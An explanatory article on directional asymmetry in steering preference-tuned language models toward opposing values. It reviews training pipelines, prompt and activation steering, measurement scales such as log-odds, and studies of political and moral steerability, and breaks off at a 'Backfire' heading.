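# Why preference-tuned language models are easier to steer toward some values than others

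## Steering, values and preference tuning

People ask chatbots built on language models for advice on questions where values conflict, such as whether to leave a safe job, how strictly to raise a child, or how much a government should tax. Deployers and users can steer such a model, meaning they deliberately push its answers toward a particular value. Equal pushes in opposite directions often move the model by unequal amounts.

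In a hypothetical case, a company runs a careers assistant on a commercial language model and tests it on 100 questions, each from someone choosing between a steady job and a riskier one with more freedom. With no instruction about values, the assistant recommends the freer job 60 times. When the company adds the line "Give priority to the user's independence", the count rises to 85. When it replaces that line with "Give priority to the user's security", the count falls to 50. The two lines differ by one word, but the first changed the count by 25 and the second by only 10. The number of answers available to switch cannot explain this difference, since 60 could have switched to the steady job and only 40 to the freer one.

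A business with cautious clients would get less of what it asked for than one with adventurous clients. Whether that is a fault depends on the source of the resistance. It may be a guardrail, which a developer intended and can justify, or value lock-in, a leaning that nobody chose and that authorised users struggle to change.

### How a preference-tuned model is made

Developers build these models in three main stages, each with its own data. Few companies publish that data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for a family of models, which makes it a convenient example.

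The first step is pretraining. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text by adjusting the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls and academic PDFs, and then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of language and facts, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. It has also learned from the mixture of opinions in its sources.

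In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate example responses to prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the early version of this pipeline that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, and contractors wrote the example responses. Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of Olmo 3, used 2.15 million prompts, many of them with answers written by other language models. After SFT, the model responds like an assistant and has also picked up positions on questions of value. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked Llama and Qwen models 550 value-laden questions at many points during their training, and found that SFT did the most to set the models' stances.

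The third step, preference optimisation, trains the model on comparisons. Each prompt has at least two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked outputs on 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts then pushed the language model toward outputs the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and simpler method, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model.

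Training a model on the contrast between two responses has a different effect from training it on good responses alone. When Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of Olmo 3 and continued SFT on the preferred responses, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained it to prefer those responses over weaker ones, the score rose to 72.9. Preference tuning should therefore have little effect on a value that both responses express equally. Consistent with this, Bhatia and colleagues found that preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values, and that ordinary preference optimisation seldom changed the stances that SFT had set.

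The data used in preference tuning only loosely represents "human preferences". Ouyang and colleagues stated that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and the researchers themselves. For Olmo 3 Instruct, language models largely replaced the contractors. In many of its pairs, the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, because the larger model's answer was expected to usually be better. In others, a GPT model judged the responses. About a tenth of the 259,922 preference prompts concern safety. Most of the rest cover mathematics, coding, science, chat and instruction-following, and no category is dedicated to moral or political trade-offs. If preference tuning does make the model favor one value over another, such as security or independence, that is probably a by-product.

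A model trained with preference optimisation is a preference-tuned model, even if other training follows. Recent open models add reinforcement learning at the end, much of it on tasks whose answers a program can check. Olmo 3 is one example. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer one, trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order.

### Four ways to steer

The most common tool for steering a model is the system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation. It can be a single sentence or a full character description. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested political personas of 70 to 250 words, addressed to the model as "you", on seven commercial models. The models' answers changed a great deal. The choice of persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic answers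 and 93% in social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The first two figures are high partly because the personas were designed to span the political range, but they still show that the models don't resist steering in general, so the puzzle is why they move more easily toward some values than others.

Developers who build products on a model can normally write its system prompt. Users can put the same words in a message, though the model may give them less priority there. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and the higher level takes precedence when instructions conflict.

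Worked examples are another way to steer a model by prompt, and they require no special access to it. The prompt shows a few questions already answered in the desired way, and the model tends to continue the pattern. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save from death. One of their attempts to influence the choice used three examples in which the favoured group was saved despite being smaller.

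Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. A researcher collects texts that express security and texts that express self-direction, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes pushes the output toward one value, and subtracting it pushes the output toward the other. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, used this method on three open models and reported results for the weakest setting that had a clear effect, because stronger ones degraded the text. The method requires access to the model's internals, so in practice only the developer and people who run a model with public weights can use it.

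Further training repeats SFT or preference optimisation on new data. It changes the model's weights, so its effect needs no reminder in the prompt. Anyone with enough hardware can do this to a model whose weights are public. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider to offer it, and OpenAI is phasing it out. Its documentation page *Direct preference optimization* still explains how customers can train on their own preference pairs, but adds that the fine-tuning platform no longer accepts new users, so new customers have to steer by prompt. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.

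Comparing how easily a model can be steered in two directions requires matched pushes, and researchers match them in different ways. Blandfort and colleagues swap the name of the favoured group in an otherwise identical sentence. Bućan and colleagues keep the template, length range and form of address constant across personas. Activation steering uses the same vector for both directions and reverses its sign for one of them, which is about as exact as matching gets. Even so, these methods match only the form of the pushes. A portrait of a hardline authoritarian may be more extreme than a portrait of a radical libertarian written to the same template, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how extreme each one is.

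### From values to axes

Much of the research takes its pairs of opposing values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic values identifies ten broad goals that people in all cultures appear to recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone). Schwartz arranges them in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible, so that one act can serve both, and values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, is opposite conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

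These values conflict because acting on one can work against the other. Someone who takes a steady job gives up some independence, though they can pursue it on another occasion. Neither value is a vice, so a reasonable user could want either one, which makes these oppositions suitable for studying steering. Liscio and colleagues built their test conversations on two of them, self-direction against security and universalism against power. Before any steering, all three of their models leaned toward self-direction and, more weakly, toward universalism. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used about 31.8 million queries to describe 106 models in terms of Schwartz's ten values.

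Personality traits and ethical attitudes give simpler axes, which run from more of a trait or attitude to less of it. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) used dimensions such as agreeableness, conscientiousness and the belief that ends justify means. They put a few statements typical of one end into the system prompt as principles, then asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say a new statement. Moral Foundations Theory, another common framework, distinguishes care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. As Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Geometry*, the theory names no opposing pairs, so a researcher who wants an opposite for loyalty has to supply one.

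Political studies mostly use two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian or progressive to authoritarian or traditional. A model reads statements and labels each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers convert the labels to numbers. Bućan and colleagues used 70 such statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models an authoritarian-left persona and counted how many answers pointed in the requested direction. The average was 74% on the economic axis but only 48% on the social axis, a difference that a single left–right score would hide.

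All these instruments depend heavily on forced choices, such as A or B, yes or no, or one label out of five. These answers are easy to count, but they are only a proxy for a value, and possibly a poor one. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured Schwartz's values in eight open models by questionnaire, and also by the probability each model assigned to value-laden replies to everyday queries. Two versions of the questionnaire ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaire and the reply probabilities was only about 0.3. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers in recognisably human ways but produced no such shift in the reply probabilities. The personas described kinds of people and did not ask for a value outright, so this result may not apply to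 direct instructions. It is still a reason to distrust any steering effect that appears only in multiple-choice answers.

*GYROval* (2026) cites studies that disagree about the direction of the distortion. Questionnaires seem to be a sounder proxy for political leanings. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models raised and stressed in open-ended text, and placed all eight in the libertarian-left quadrant, where questionnaires usually place models too.

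### Baseline, steerability and directional asymmetry

Blandfort and colleagues test each question with no push, with a push toward option A, and with a matched push toward option B.

The baseline is how the model answers without steering. In the careers example, the model recommends the freer job 60 times out of 100, so the baseline skew, or distance from the midpoint, is 10. The baseline is an estimate because a model can give different answers when sampled twice. Blandfort and colleagues reran all their baselines and found average changes of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on their three tests, much smaller than the 12 to 18 points by which steering moved the answers.

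Steerability is how far a given push moves behaviour from the baseline. The careers assistant's steerability is 25 points toward independence and 10 toward security. These figures depend on the push as much as on the model, so a longer or blunter instruction would give different ones. Steerability is negative when an instruction backfires, moving the answers against the push. This would have happened if the security instruction had raised the count for the freer job to 66.

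Directional asymmetry is the difference in steerability between matched pushes in opposite value directions, here 15 percentage points. Percentage points are a crude unit when the baseline is off centre, so researchers often use log-odds or steerability indices that account for the baseline instead.

There are five possible causes, and more than one may apply to the same model. A model that already leans toward one value has more room to move toward the opposite one, and Bućan and colleagues attribute conflicting results in earlier political audits to this skewed baseline. The training data may contain more examples of one value than of its opposite, or more persuasive ones. The penalty for diverging from the reference model may make it easier to strengthen an answer that model already tends to give than to build up one it rarely gives. Safety training can leave a refusal prior, a tendency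 to decline a kind of request whatever the details, and one end of a value axis may trigger it more often than the other. Finally, the network may not represent opposed values as opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues found that steering vectors for a 20-value version of Schwartz's circle only partly matched the theory, with a correlation of at most 0.51 in a base model and 0.33 in its instruction-tuned counterpart.

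## Measuring resistance when the model does not start in the middle

A model that leans toward one value has more room to move away from that value than further toward it. It can therefore seem harder to steer toward the value than away from it, even when the steering is equally strong in both directions. To measure resistance, researchers have to correct for the starting point, and the result can depend on the scale they use to do so.

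### One push on three scales

Suppose a careers assistant recommends the freer job with a probability of 80%. The odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A push toward independence that adds one unit raises the log-odds to 2.39, a probability of about 92%. A matched push toward security that subtracts one unit lowers them to 0.39, a probability of about 60%.

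The two pushes are equal in log-odds. In percentage points, the security push looks stronger, because it moved the model by 20 points and the independence push moved it by 12. The order reverses if the researcher divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. The independence push covered 58% of the distance to 100%, while the security push covered 26% of the distance to zero.

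The table gives the same calculation for other baselines, always with one unit of log-odds each way.

| Baseline | After push up | After push down | Change in points (up / down) | Share of room (up / down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.1 / 23.1 | 46% / 46% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 59.5% | 11.6 / 20.5 | 58% / 26% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 87.5% | 3.1 / 7.5 | 62% / 8% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 0.6 / 1.7 | 63% / 2% |

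The cause is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probability. From a baseline probability p, a small push of size d in log-odds changes the probability by roughly p(1 − p)d. The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a baseline of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. The flattening of the curve near 100% is called the ceiling effect, and the matching flattening near zero is the floor effect.

The careers assistant in the opening example also moves further toward independence than toward security on the other two scales. It shifts by 1.33 units of log-odds toward independence and 0.41 toward security. As a share of the available room, the shifts are 63% and 17%.

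### The case for log-odds, and its limits

A language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and the difference between the logits of two answers equals the log-odds between them. Log-odds are therefore close to what the network computes. There is also some evidence that steering adds up on this scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 worked examples of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, while also applying activation steering at various strengths. They then recorded the probability that the model would answer a yes-or-no question as the persona would. A simple formula predicted the results:

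log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data.

This formula has a single coefficient, a, for steering in both directions. A model that followed it exactly would have no directional asymmetry in log-odds, and any unevenness in its percentages would come from the starting point, so the formula is a useful null hypothesis. However, Bigelow and colleagues found that it stopped holding under very strong steering and that their vectors had no clear effect on some models. They also worked with small models and two-way choices, so it is unclear how well the formula applies to long prompts or free text.

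Log-odds are infinite when a model gives the same answer every time, so Blandfort and colleagues add 0.5 to the count for each answer before calculating the odds. With this correction, 100 identical answers out of 100 give log-odds of 5.3, but 1,000 out of 1,000 give 7.6. When nearly all the answers are the same, the apparent strength of a push therefore depends partly on how many times the researcher sampled the model.

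Pooling different questions causes a less obvious error. Suppose the 80% baseline comes from 100 questions, 60 on which the model always recommends the freer job and 40 on which it is undecided at 50%. A one-unit push moves only the undecided questions, so the total rises to 89% or falls to 71%, about 9 points either way. But the log-odds of the total change by 0.73 upward and 0.50 downward, an asymmetry that no individual question has. Calculating the change for each question before averaging avoids this error, but it requires the model's probabilities or many repeated answers per question.

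### The steerability indices of 2024

Miehling and colleagues made an early attempt to build the baseline into the measure. They tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 persona dimensions, each with a positive pole (more of the trait) and a negative pole (less of it). From a model's yes-or-no answers they estimated a profile, a probability distribution for how often the model answers toward the positive pole. They compared profiles by Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. Their index for steering toward the positive pole is:

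[W(base, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(bottom, top)

W is the Wasserstein distance, "top" is the profile of a model that always answers toward the positive pole, and "bottom" is its opposite. The numerator measures how much closer steering moved the model to "top". For the negative direction, "bottom" replaces "top" in the numerator.

The denominator matters most here. Miehling and colleagues call the distance from the baseline to a pole the model's steering capacity in that direction, but they divide the shift from the baseline by the full range, not by this capacity. Since the top and bottom profiles lie very close to 1 and 0, the index is roughly a change in percentage points, and a baseline near one pole limits how high the index toward that pole can go. Llama-3-8B had a baseline of 0.978 on agreeableness, so its index toward more agreeableness could hardly exceed 0.02, however easy the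 model was to steer, while its index toward less could reach 0.98.

With one steering statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B averaged +0.22 toward the positive pole and −0.56 toward the negative one. (The minus sign marks the direction of movement, not a backfire.) The paper concludes that models tend to be more steerable in the negative direction. Its appendix lists the baselines, though, and for Llama-3-8B 25 of the 32 are above 0.5. Their average is 0.75, which leaves three times as much room below as above. Dividing each index by the average room gives a different picture:

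| Model | Average baseline | Size of index (positive / negative) | Share of room (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.22 / 0.56 | 88% / 75% |
| Granite-13B | 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 43% / 21% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.31 | 40% / 41% |
| Granite-7B | 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 15% / 24% |

These shares are rough, because the published averages cover only some groups of dimensions, while the baselines here cover all 32. Share of room also overstates how easily a model moves toward the nearer pole, as the 80% example showed, so the table does not establish that Llama-3-8B moves up more easily than down. But the general lean toward the negative pole remains in only one of the four models, Granite-7B. A firmer answer would require repeating the calculation in log-odds for each dimension.

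The positive end of a scale is not always the desirable one. A higher score means more kindness on the agreeableness scale, but more psychopathy on the psychopathy scale. Llama-3-8B's baseline on the psychopathy scale was 0.27, so the cap limits steering away from psychopathy. Reading "easier to steer negatively" as "easier to corrupt" therefore confuses the direction of a change with whether it is desirable.

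Political averages are even harder to interpret because the benchmark has separate scales for liberal and conservative views, so steering in the positive direction moves a model left on one scale and right on the other. The scales are also not exact opposites. Llama-3-8B scored 0.990 on the liberal scale and 0.584 on the conservative one, but if the scales were exact opposites, its conservative score would have been 0.01.

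Miehling and colleagues also plotted the indices against the number of steering statements and found that they levelled off early for some models. They suggest that more capable models need fewer statements to infer the request. Where the baseline is already high, the index could instead level off early because it has little room to rise.

### How far a model moves and how close it gets

Bućan and colleagues ran their political audit in May 2026 on seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They used 12 personas, with three strengths each of economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian. Every model answered the 70 statements ten times under each persona and ten times with no persona, for 63,700 answers in all. They scored each political axis from 0 to 100.

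It measures asymmetry in two ways. Displacement is the distance between a model's baseline and its steered position. Proximity is the distance that still separates the steered position from the pole the persona calls for, so a lower figure is better. For the strongest persona in each direction, the averages were:

| Persona | Displacement | Distance left to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
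| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |

Measured by displacement, the models were easier to steer toward the economic right and toward authority. Measured by proximity, the order reverses on the economic axis, because the left persona brought the models closer to its target even though they moved less. Bućan and colleagues explain that six of the seven models started in the left-progressive quarter of the map, so they had further to move to reach a right-wing target. In their view, earlier reports that models are more steerable toward the right may reflect where the models started rather than how much they resisted steering.

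The 80% example suggests a way to test this explanation. When two pushes are equal in log-odds, the push toward the farther pole always moves the model more, while the push toward the nearer pole always leaves it closer to its target. The starting point can therefore make each pole come out ahead on one measure, but it cannot put the farther pole ahead on both. The economic result is split in this way, as the starting point would predict. On the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition, all seven models started on the progressive side, farther from the authoritarian persona's target. That persona moved them more than the opposing one did and also left them closer to its target, which the starting point does not explain.

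The social personas were mainly about authority and liberty, and a committed libertarian need not be a progressive, so the audit's government axis, which runs from authority to liberty, is a more direct check. The models started close to its middle, at about 56 on average, with higher scores meaning more liberty. The authoritarian persona lowered the score by 49.9 points to about 6, which is 89% of the room available in that direction. The libertarian persona raised it by 29.3 points to about 85, which is 67%. The authoritarian shift was therefore 1.7 times the libertarian one, whereas it would have been about 1.3 times if both personas had moved the score through the same share of the available room.

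Bućan and colleagues take the government-axis result as confirmation of the geometric reading because every persona moved the models in the intended direction and only the size of the shifts differed. But unequal shifts from matched pushes are a directional asymmetry, and a baseline of 56 is too close to the middle to explain this one. Geometry explains the economic result well but only partly explains the authoritarian result.

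The remainder has several possible sources, some of which have nothing to do with resistance in the model. For example, the two personas may not be equally extreme. The strength of the persona also matters, because on the economic axis, five of the seven models moved less far left under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle version. Comparing only the strongest personas therefore understates how far left those models can go.

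Displacement also has a weakness, because the audit calculates it on a map with two axes, economic and social, while each persona's target lies on only one. If an economic persona also makes a model more traditional, that sideways movement adds to the displacement. Sideways movement did occur in a follow-up, where personas that stated only an economic position and a view of government also moved the models' society scores, over ranges of 32 to 62 points.

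Even a baseline score near 50 is ambiguous, because a model can get it by taking each side equally often or by taking no side. Getting a model to switch sides is different from getting a neutral one to take a side. With no persona, the models chose "neutral" for 38% of their answers, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. That share fell to 2% under the radical left persona and to less than 1% under the strongest authoritarian and libertarian personas.

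### Persona studies that found a rightward asymmetry

The earlier reports include two studies by a University of Queensland group and its collaborators. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024), four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, while playing each of 200,000 synthetic characters. The researchers then added the label "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every character and measured how the answers changed. This is a simple way to match the pushes in the two directions, since the two versions of a prompt differ by only a couple of words. The baseline is the model playing an unlabelled character rather than the unsteered model.

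The paper reports strong shifts toward the right-authoritarian corner and more limited ones toward the left-libertarian corner. It suggests that the models already leaned left-libertarian and had little room to move further, which is another case of the ceiling effect. But the figures are more mixed. On a scale from −10 to 10, Mistral moved 2.18 points left under the left-libertarian label and only 1.18 points right under the right-authoritarian one. Zephyr also moved further left than right. The reported asymmetry came mostly from Llama and Qwen.

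The group then repeated the experiment with the same four small models and three large ones in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). The right-authoritarian label again moved every model right and toward authority, but the effects of the left-libertarian label on the small models looked quite different from before. In the table, negative numbers are movements in the intended direction, toward the left or liberty.

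| Model | First study (economic / social) | Second study (economic / social) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −2.18 / −1.57 | +0.68 / −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.16 / +0.68 | −0.74 / −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 / +0.47 | +2.83 / −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | −1.99 / −1.27 | +1.12 / −1.09 |

Six of the eight signs changed, including all four on the economic axis. The second study used cleaned-up character descriptions and slightly different labels (such as "left leaning libertarian"), and it restricted the output to the four permitted answers, which ruled out refusals. Any of these changes may have contributed. Small models' responses to the left-libertarian label are too unstable to support a conclusion about their values. In the second study's own checks, rewording the instruction moved Mistral's average social score by about 1.5 points, more than the left-libertarian label did.

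The large models gave more consistent results. Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B all moved in the intended direction under both labels, but they moved much further under the right-authoritarian label. The left-libertarian label shifted them by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the economic axis and 1.9 to 2.4 on the social axis. The right-authoritarian label shifted them by 4.7 to 5.6 points on the economic axis and 6.9 to 7.2 on the social axis. A small check on GPT-5.1 with 100 characters showed the same pattern.

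It is unclear how much of this is resistance. Bernardelle and colleagues measured the size of the shifts and compared it with the spread of scores across characters. Neither measure adjusts for how far the scores could move in each direction, and most of the unlabelled characters were already in the left-libertarian quarter. Part of the gap in the large models therefore comes from the starting position, as Bućan and colleagues argue. Limited room cannot explain the backfires, however, because it can reduce a shift to zero but not reverse it. In the second study, telling Qwen2.5-7B to play a left-leaning libertarian moved it 2.83 points to the right, further than telling it to play a right-leaning authoritarian did. The cause could be a misunderstanding of the label, an artefact of the forced answers or an actual reaction against the push.

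### What a fair measure must report

A fair report includes the baseline and both steered positions, so that readers can convert between scales themselves, along with the share of neutral and missing answers at each position. Log-odds calculated for each question are the best default for comparing the strength of two steering effects. A fair report also includes the distance to the target, which measures how close the model ends up to the intended position. This matters to a company with cautious clients, because a model that starts far from security may respond normally to the instruction and still give security too little weight.

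Measuring resistance at a single steering strength is not enough, because the most radical left-wing persona often overshot. The usual alternative is to measure the slope across several strengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calculates a steerability score by fitting a straight line to the average logit difference at each strength. If the strengths run from negative to positive, a single line averages the two directions and hides the asymmetry, so each direction needs its own line. The paper also counts the test items that move the wrong way, which an average can hide too.

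Side effects, meaning movements in directions nobody requested, need reporting too. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) studied requests to rewrite a text, for instance to make it more formal or harder to read. They placed the original, the request and the result in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They measured side effects separately from miscalibration, which is too much or too little movement in the requested direction. For Llama-3.3-70B, the median side-effect score was 0.72, on a scale from 0 (all movement was in the requested direction) to 1 (none was). Applied to values, this method would separate a right-wing persona's effect on economic answers from its effect on answers about religion or the family.

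Chang and colleagues also accounted for the starting point in their test design. They weighted their source texts so that the starting positions covered the whole space evenly, then drew the requested changes at random. Formal and informal texts therefore counted equally, and a common request such as "more formal and longer" had no more weight than a rare one such as "more formal but shorter". Researchers can't set a model's baseline this way, but they can choose questions on which it starts at different points, such as 20%, 50% and 80%. This would show whether the model resists a value from every starting point or only near the ceiling. The questions at 50% are especially useful because percentage points, log-odds and share of room always agree there on which push was stronger, so the baseline can't explain an asymmetry that Blandfort and colleagues find among such cases.

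## Asymmetry that the starting point does not explain

Blandfort and colleagues identified about 300 cases in which a model started near 50%. On two of their three tests, roughly 40% of these cases showed a directional asymmetry.

### How the audit works

In the first test, a triage task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The groups differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality, and each has one to ten members. Every model answered all 100 combinations of group sizes eight times, with the options reversed half the time, for about 800 answers per condition.

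The other two tests adapt existing benchmarks. In BBQ, the model reads about an ambiguous scene with two people and must say, for example, which of them was forgetful. The right answer is normally "unknown", but Blandfort and colleagues removed that option, so the model had to choose between an old and a young person, or a poor and a rich one. DailyDilemmas consists of everyday moral problems, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. In this test, the push names a value, such as courage, that does not appear in the answer options.

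The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. They nearly always ran both with and without reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. The pushes were seven short cues: a survey result, the user's preference, vague hearsay ("weak evidence"), an emotional appeal, a claim about what a good assistant would do, a role such as "You are a poor person", and a set of three worked examples. Each cue had two matched versions.

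The audit measures steerability, s, in log-odds and subtracts one direction from the other:

asymmetry(A, B) = s(B) − s(A)

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical model that saves the young 60% of the time at baseline, 80% when the cue favours the young and 55% when it favours the old. Steerability toward the young is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.98. Steerability toward the old is ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.40/0.60), or 0.20. The asymmetry is 0.20 − 0.98, or −0.78, and the minus sign means the model is easier to steer toward the young. The asymmetry would be zero if the baseline lay halfway between the two steered positions in log-odds.

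Blandfort and colleagues call a baseline neutral if a binomial test cannot distinguish it from 50% at the 5% level. They test whether the asymmetry differs from zero with a Wald test, which compares the asymmetry with its standard error. With hundreds of tests, about 5% would be significant even if no model had any asymmetry, so they also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They rank all m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and count the first k results as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of those results should be false positives.

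### Results at neutral baselines

The cues moved answers by an average of 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Large shifts can be roughly symmetric. On one set of BBQ questions about age, DeepSeek without reasoning chose the old person 47% of the time, and the claim about a good assistant moved that to 2% or 95%, depending on whom it favoured. Grok without reasoning shifted in only one direction on gender in triage, despite a neutral baseline. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time.

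The table counts conditions, each of which is one combination of model, reasoning setting, question type and cue.

| Test | Neutral conditions | Significant asymmetry | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 135 | 44.4% | 43.0% |
| BBQ | 28 | 39.3% | 28.6% |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 | 8.8% | 3.4% |

The triage result is solid, since chance alone would produce about 7 significant results and the audit found 60. The BBQ percentage is much less certain. It is 11 of 28 conditions, and those 28 may come from as few as four distinct baselines, because the same model and question set can appear once for each cue. Even if all 28 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 58%.

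On DailyDilemmas, the only one of the three tests that steers toward values, 13 of the 147 neutral conditions were asymmetric, when chance would produce about 7. The other two tests steer toward groups of people, so the audit gives much stronger evidence of asymmetry between groups than between values. Blandfort and colleagues point out that neutrality is harder to define when each option carries a different value. Across all DailyDilemmas conditions, neutral or not, 18.5% were asymmetric. Some values were also easier to promote than others. Cues for patience raised the log-odds of the matching option by 0.87 on average, compared with 0.42 for honesty and 0.23 for integrity, although the dilemmas differed too.

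The results in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) seem to contradict the audit, but they are averages that would hide any asymmetry tied to a particular group or value. Kim and Flanigan told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On moral questions, the models dropped a "correct" answer 37.1% of the time and a "wrong" one 36.8% of the time. "Correct" here means agreement with a benchmark's labels, and the models agreed with those labels only 50.3% of the time before any push, so for these models the labels divided the answers almost at random.

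### What baseline bias predicts

Blandfort and colleagues also tested whether models with stronger baseline leanings have larger asymmetries. Across 1,498 conditions, they used a regression to predict the size of the asymmetry from the baseline's distance from 50%, letting the average differ by model, question type and cue. A baseline 10 percentage points further from 50% was associated with about 0.28 more asymmetry in log-odds, and the confidence interval clearly excludes zero.

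Baseline bias explained 16.5% of the variation in asymmetry across all three tests and 7% to 12% within each one. The paper's summary, "Baseline bias does not predict asymmetry", goes too far, because baseline bias does predict it weakly. Some of the remaining variation is sampling error rather than hidden structure. Adding the model, question type and cue as predictors raised the explained share to 43%.

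The direction of the relation is less clear than its existence. Models were easier to push away from their baseline preference on BBQ (a correlation of −0.37), but easier to push further toward it on triage (+0.26). For DailyDilemmas, the paper reports −0.36 in its text but a non-significant +0.07 in a plot, so the direction on that test is uncertain.

Research on how models respond to distant opinions would predict the triage pattern. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them arguments for positions at varying distances from their own. The models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the new position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. A cue against a strong leaning requires a longer move, so it should have less effect. Distance cannot explain asymmetry at a neutral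 baseline, where both options are equally far away, and on BBQ the relation between distance and effect is reversed.

The clearest BBQ example concerns wealth. When a question asked who had done something bad or embarrassing, the models chose the poor person 68% of the time on average. Cues toward the rich person lowered this to 49%, while cues toward the poor person raised it only to 71%. The shift away from the stereotype was larger in percentage points (19 against 3), in log-odds (0.79 against 0.14) and as a share of the largest possible shift (28% against 9%). The starting point alone cannot explain why one direction had the larger shift on all three measures. Many people would welcome this asymmetry, though the audit does not show that any developer intended it. The two sets of BBQ questions about age started closer to 50%, at 57% and 41%, and their average rates moved almost equally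 far in both directions in log-odds.

The wealth results on triage show why such checks are necessary. The models already preferred to save poor people, and the average asymmetry was 1.18 in log-odds, also in favour of the poor. But the average rate of saving the rich group fell from 25% to 15% under one push and rose to 37% under the other, and these shifts are nearly equal in log-odds (0.64 and 0.57). The discrepancy probably comes from a few models with baselines close to zero, where tiny changes in the rate produce large changes in log-odds.

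### Backfire

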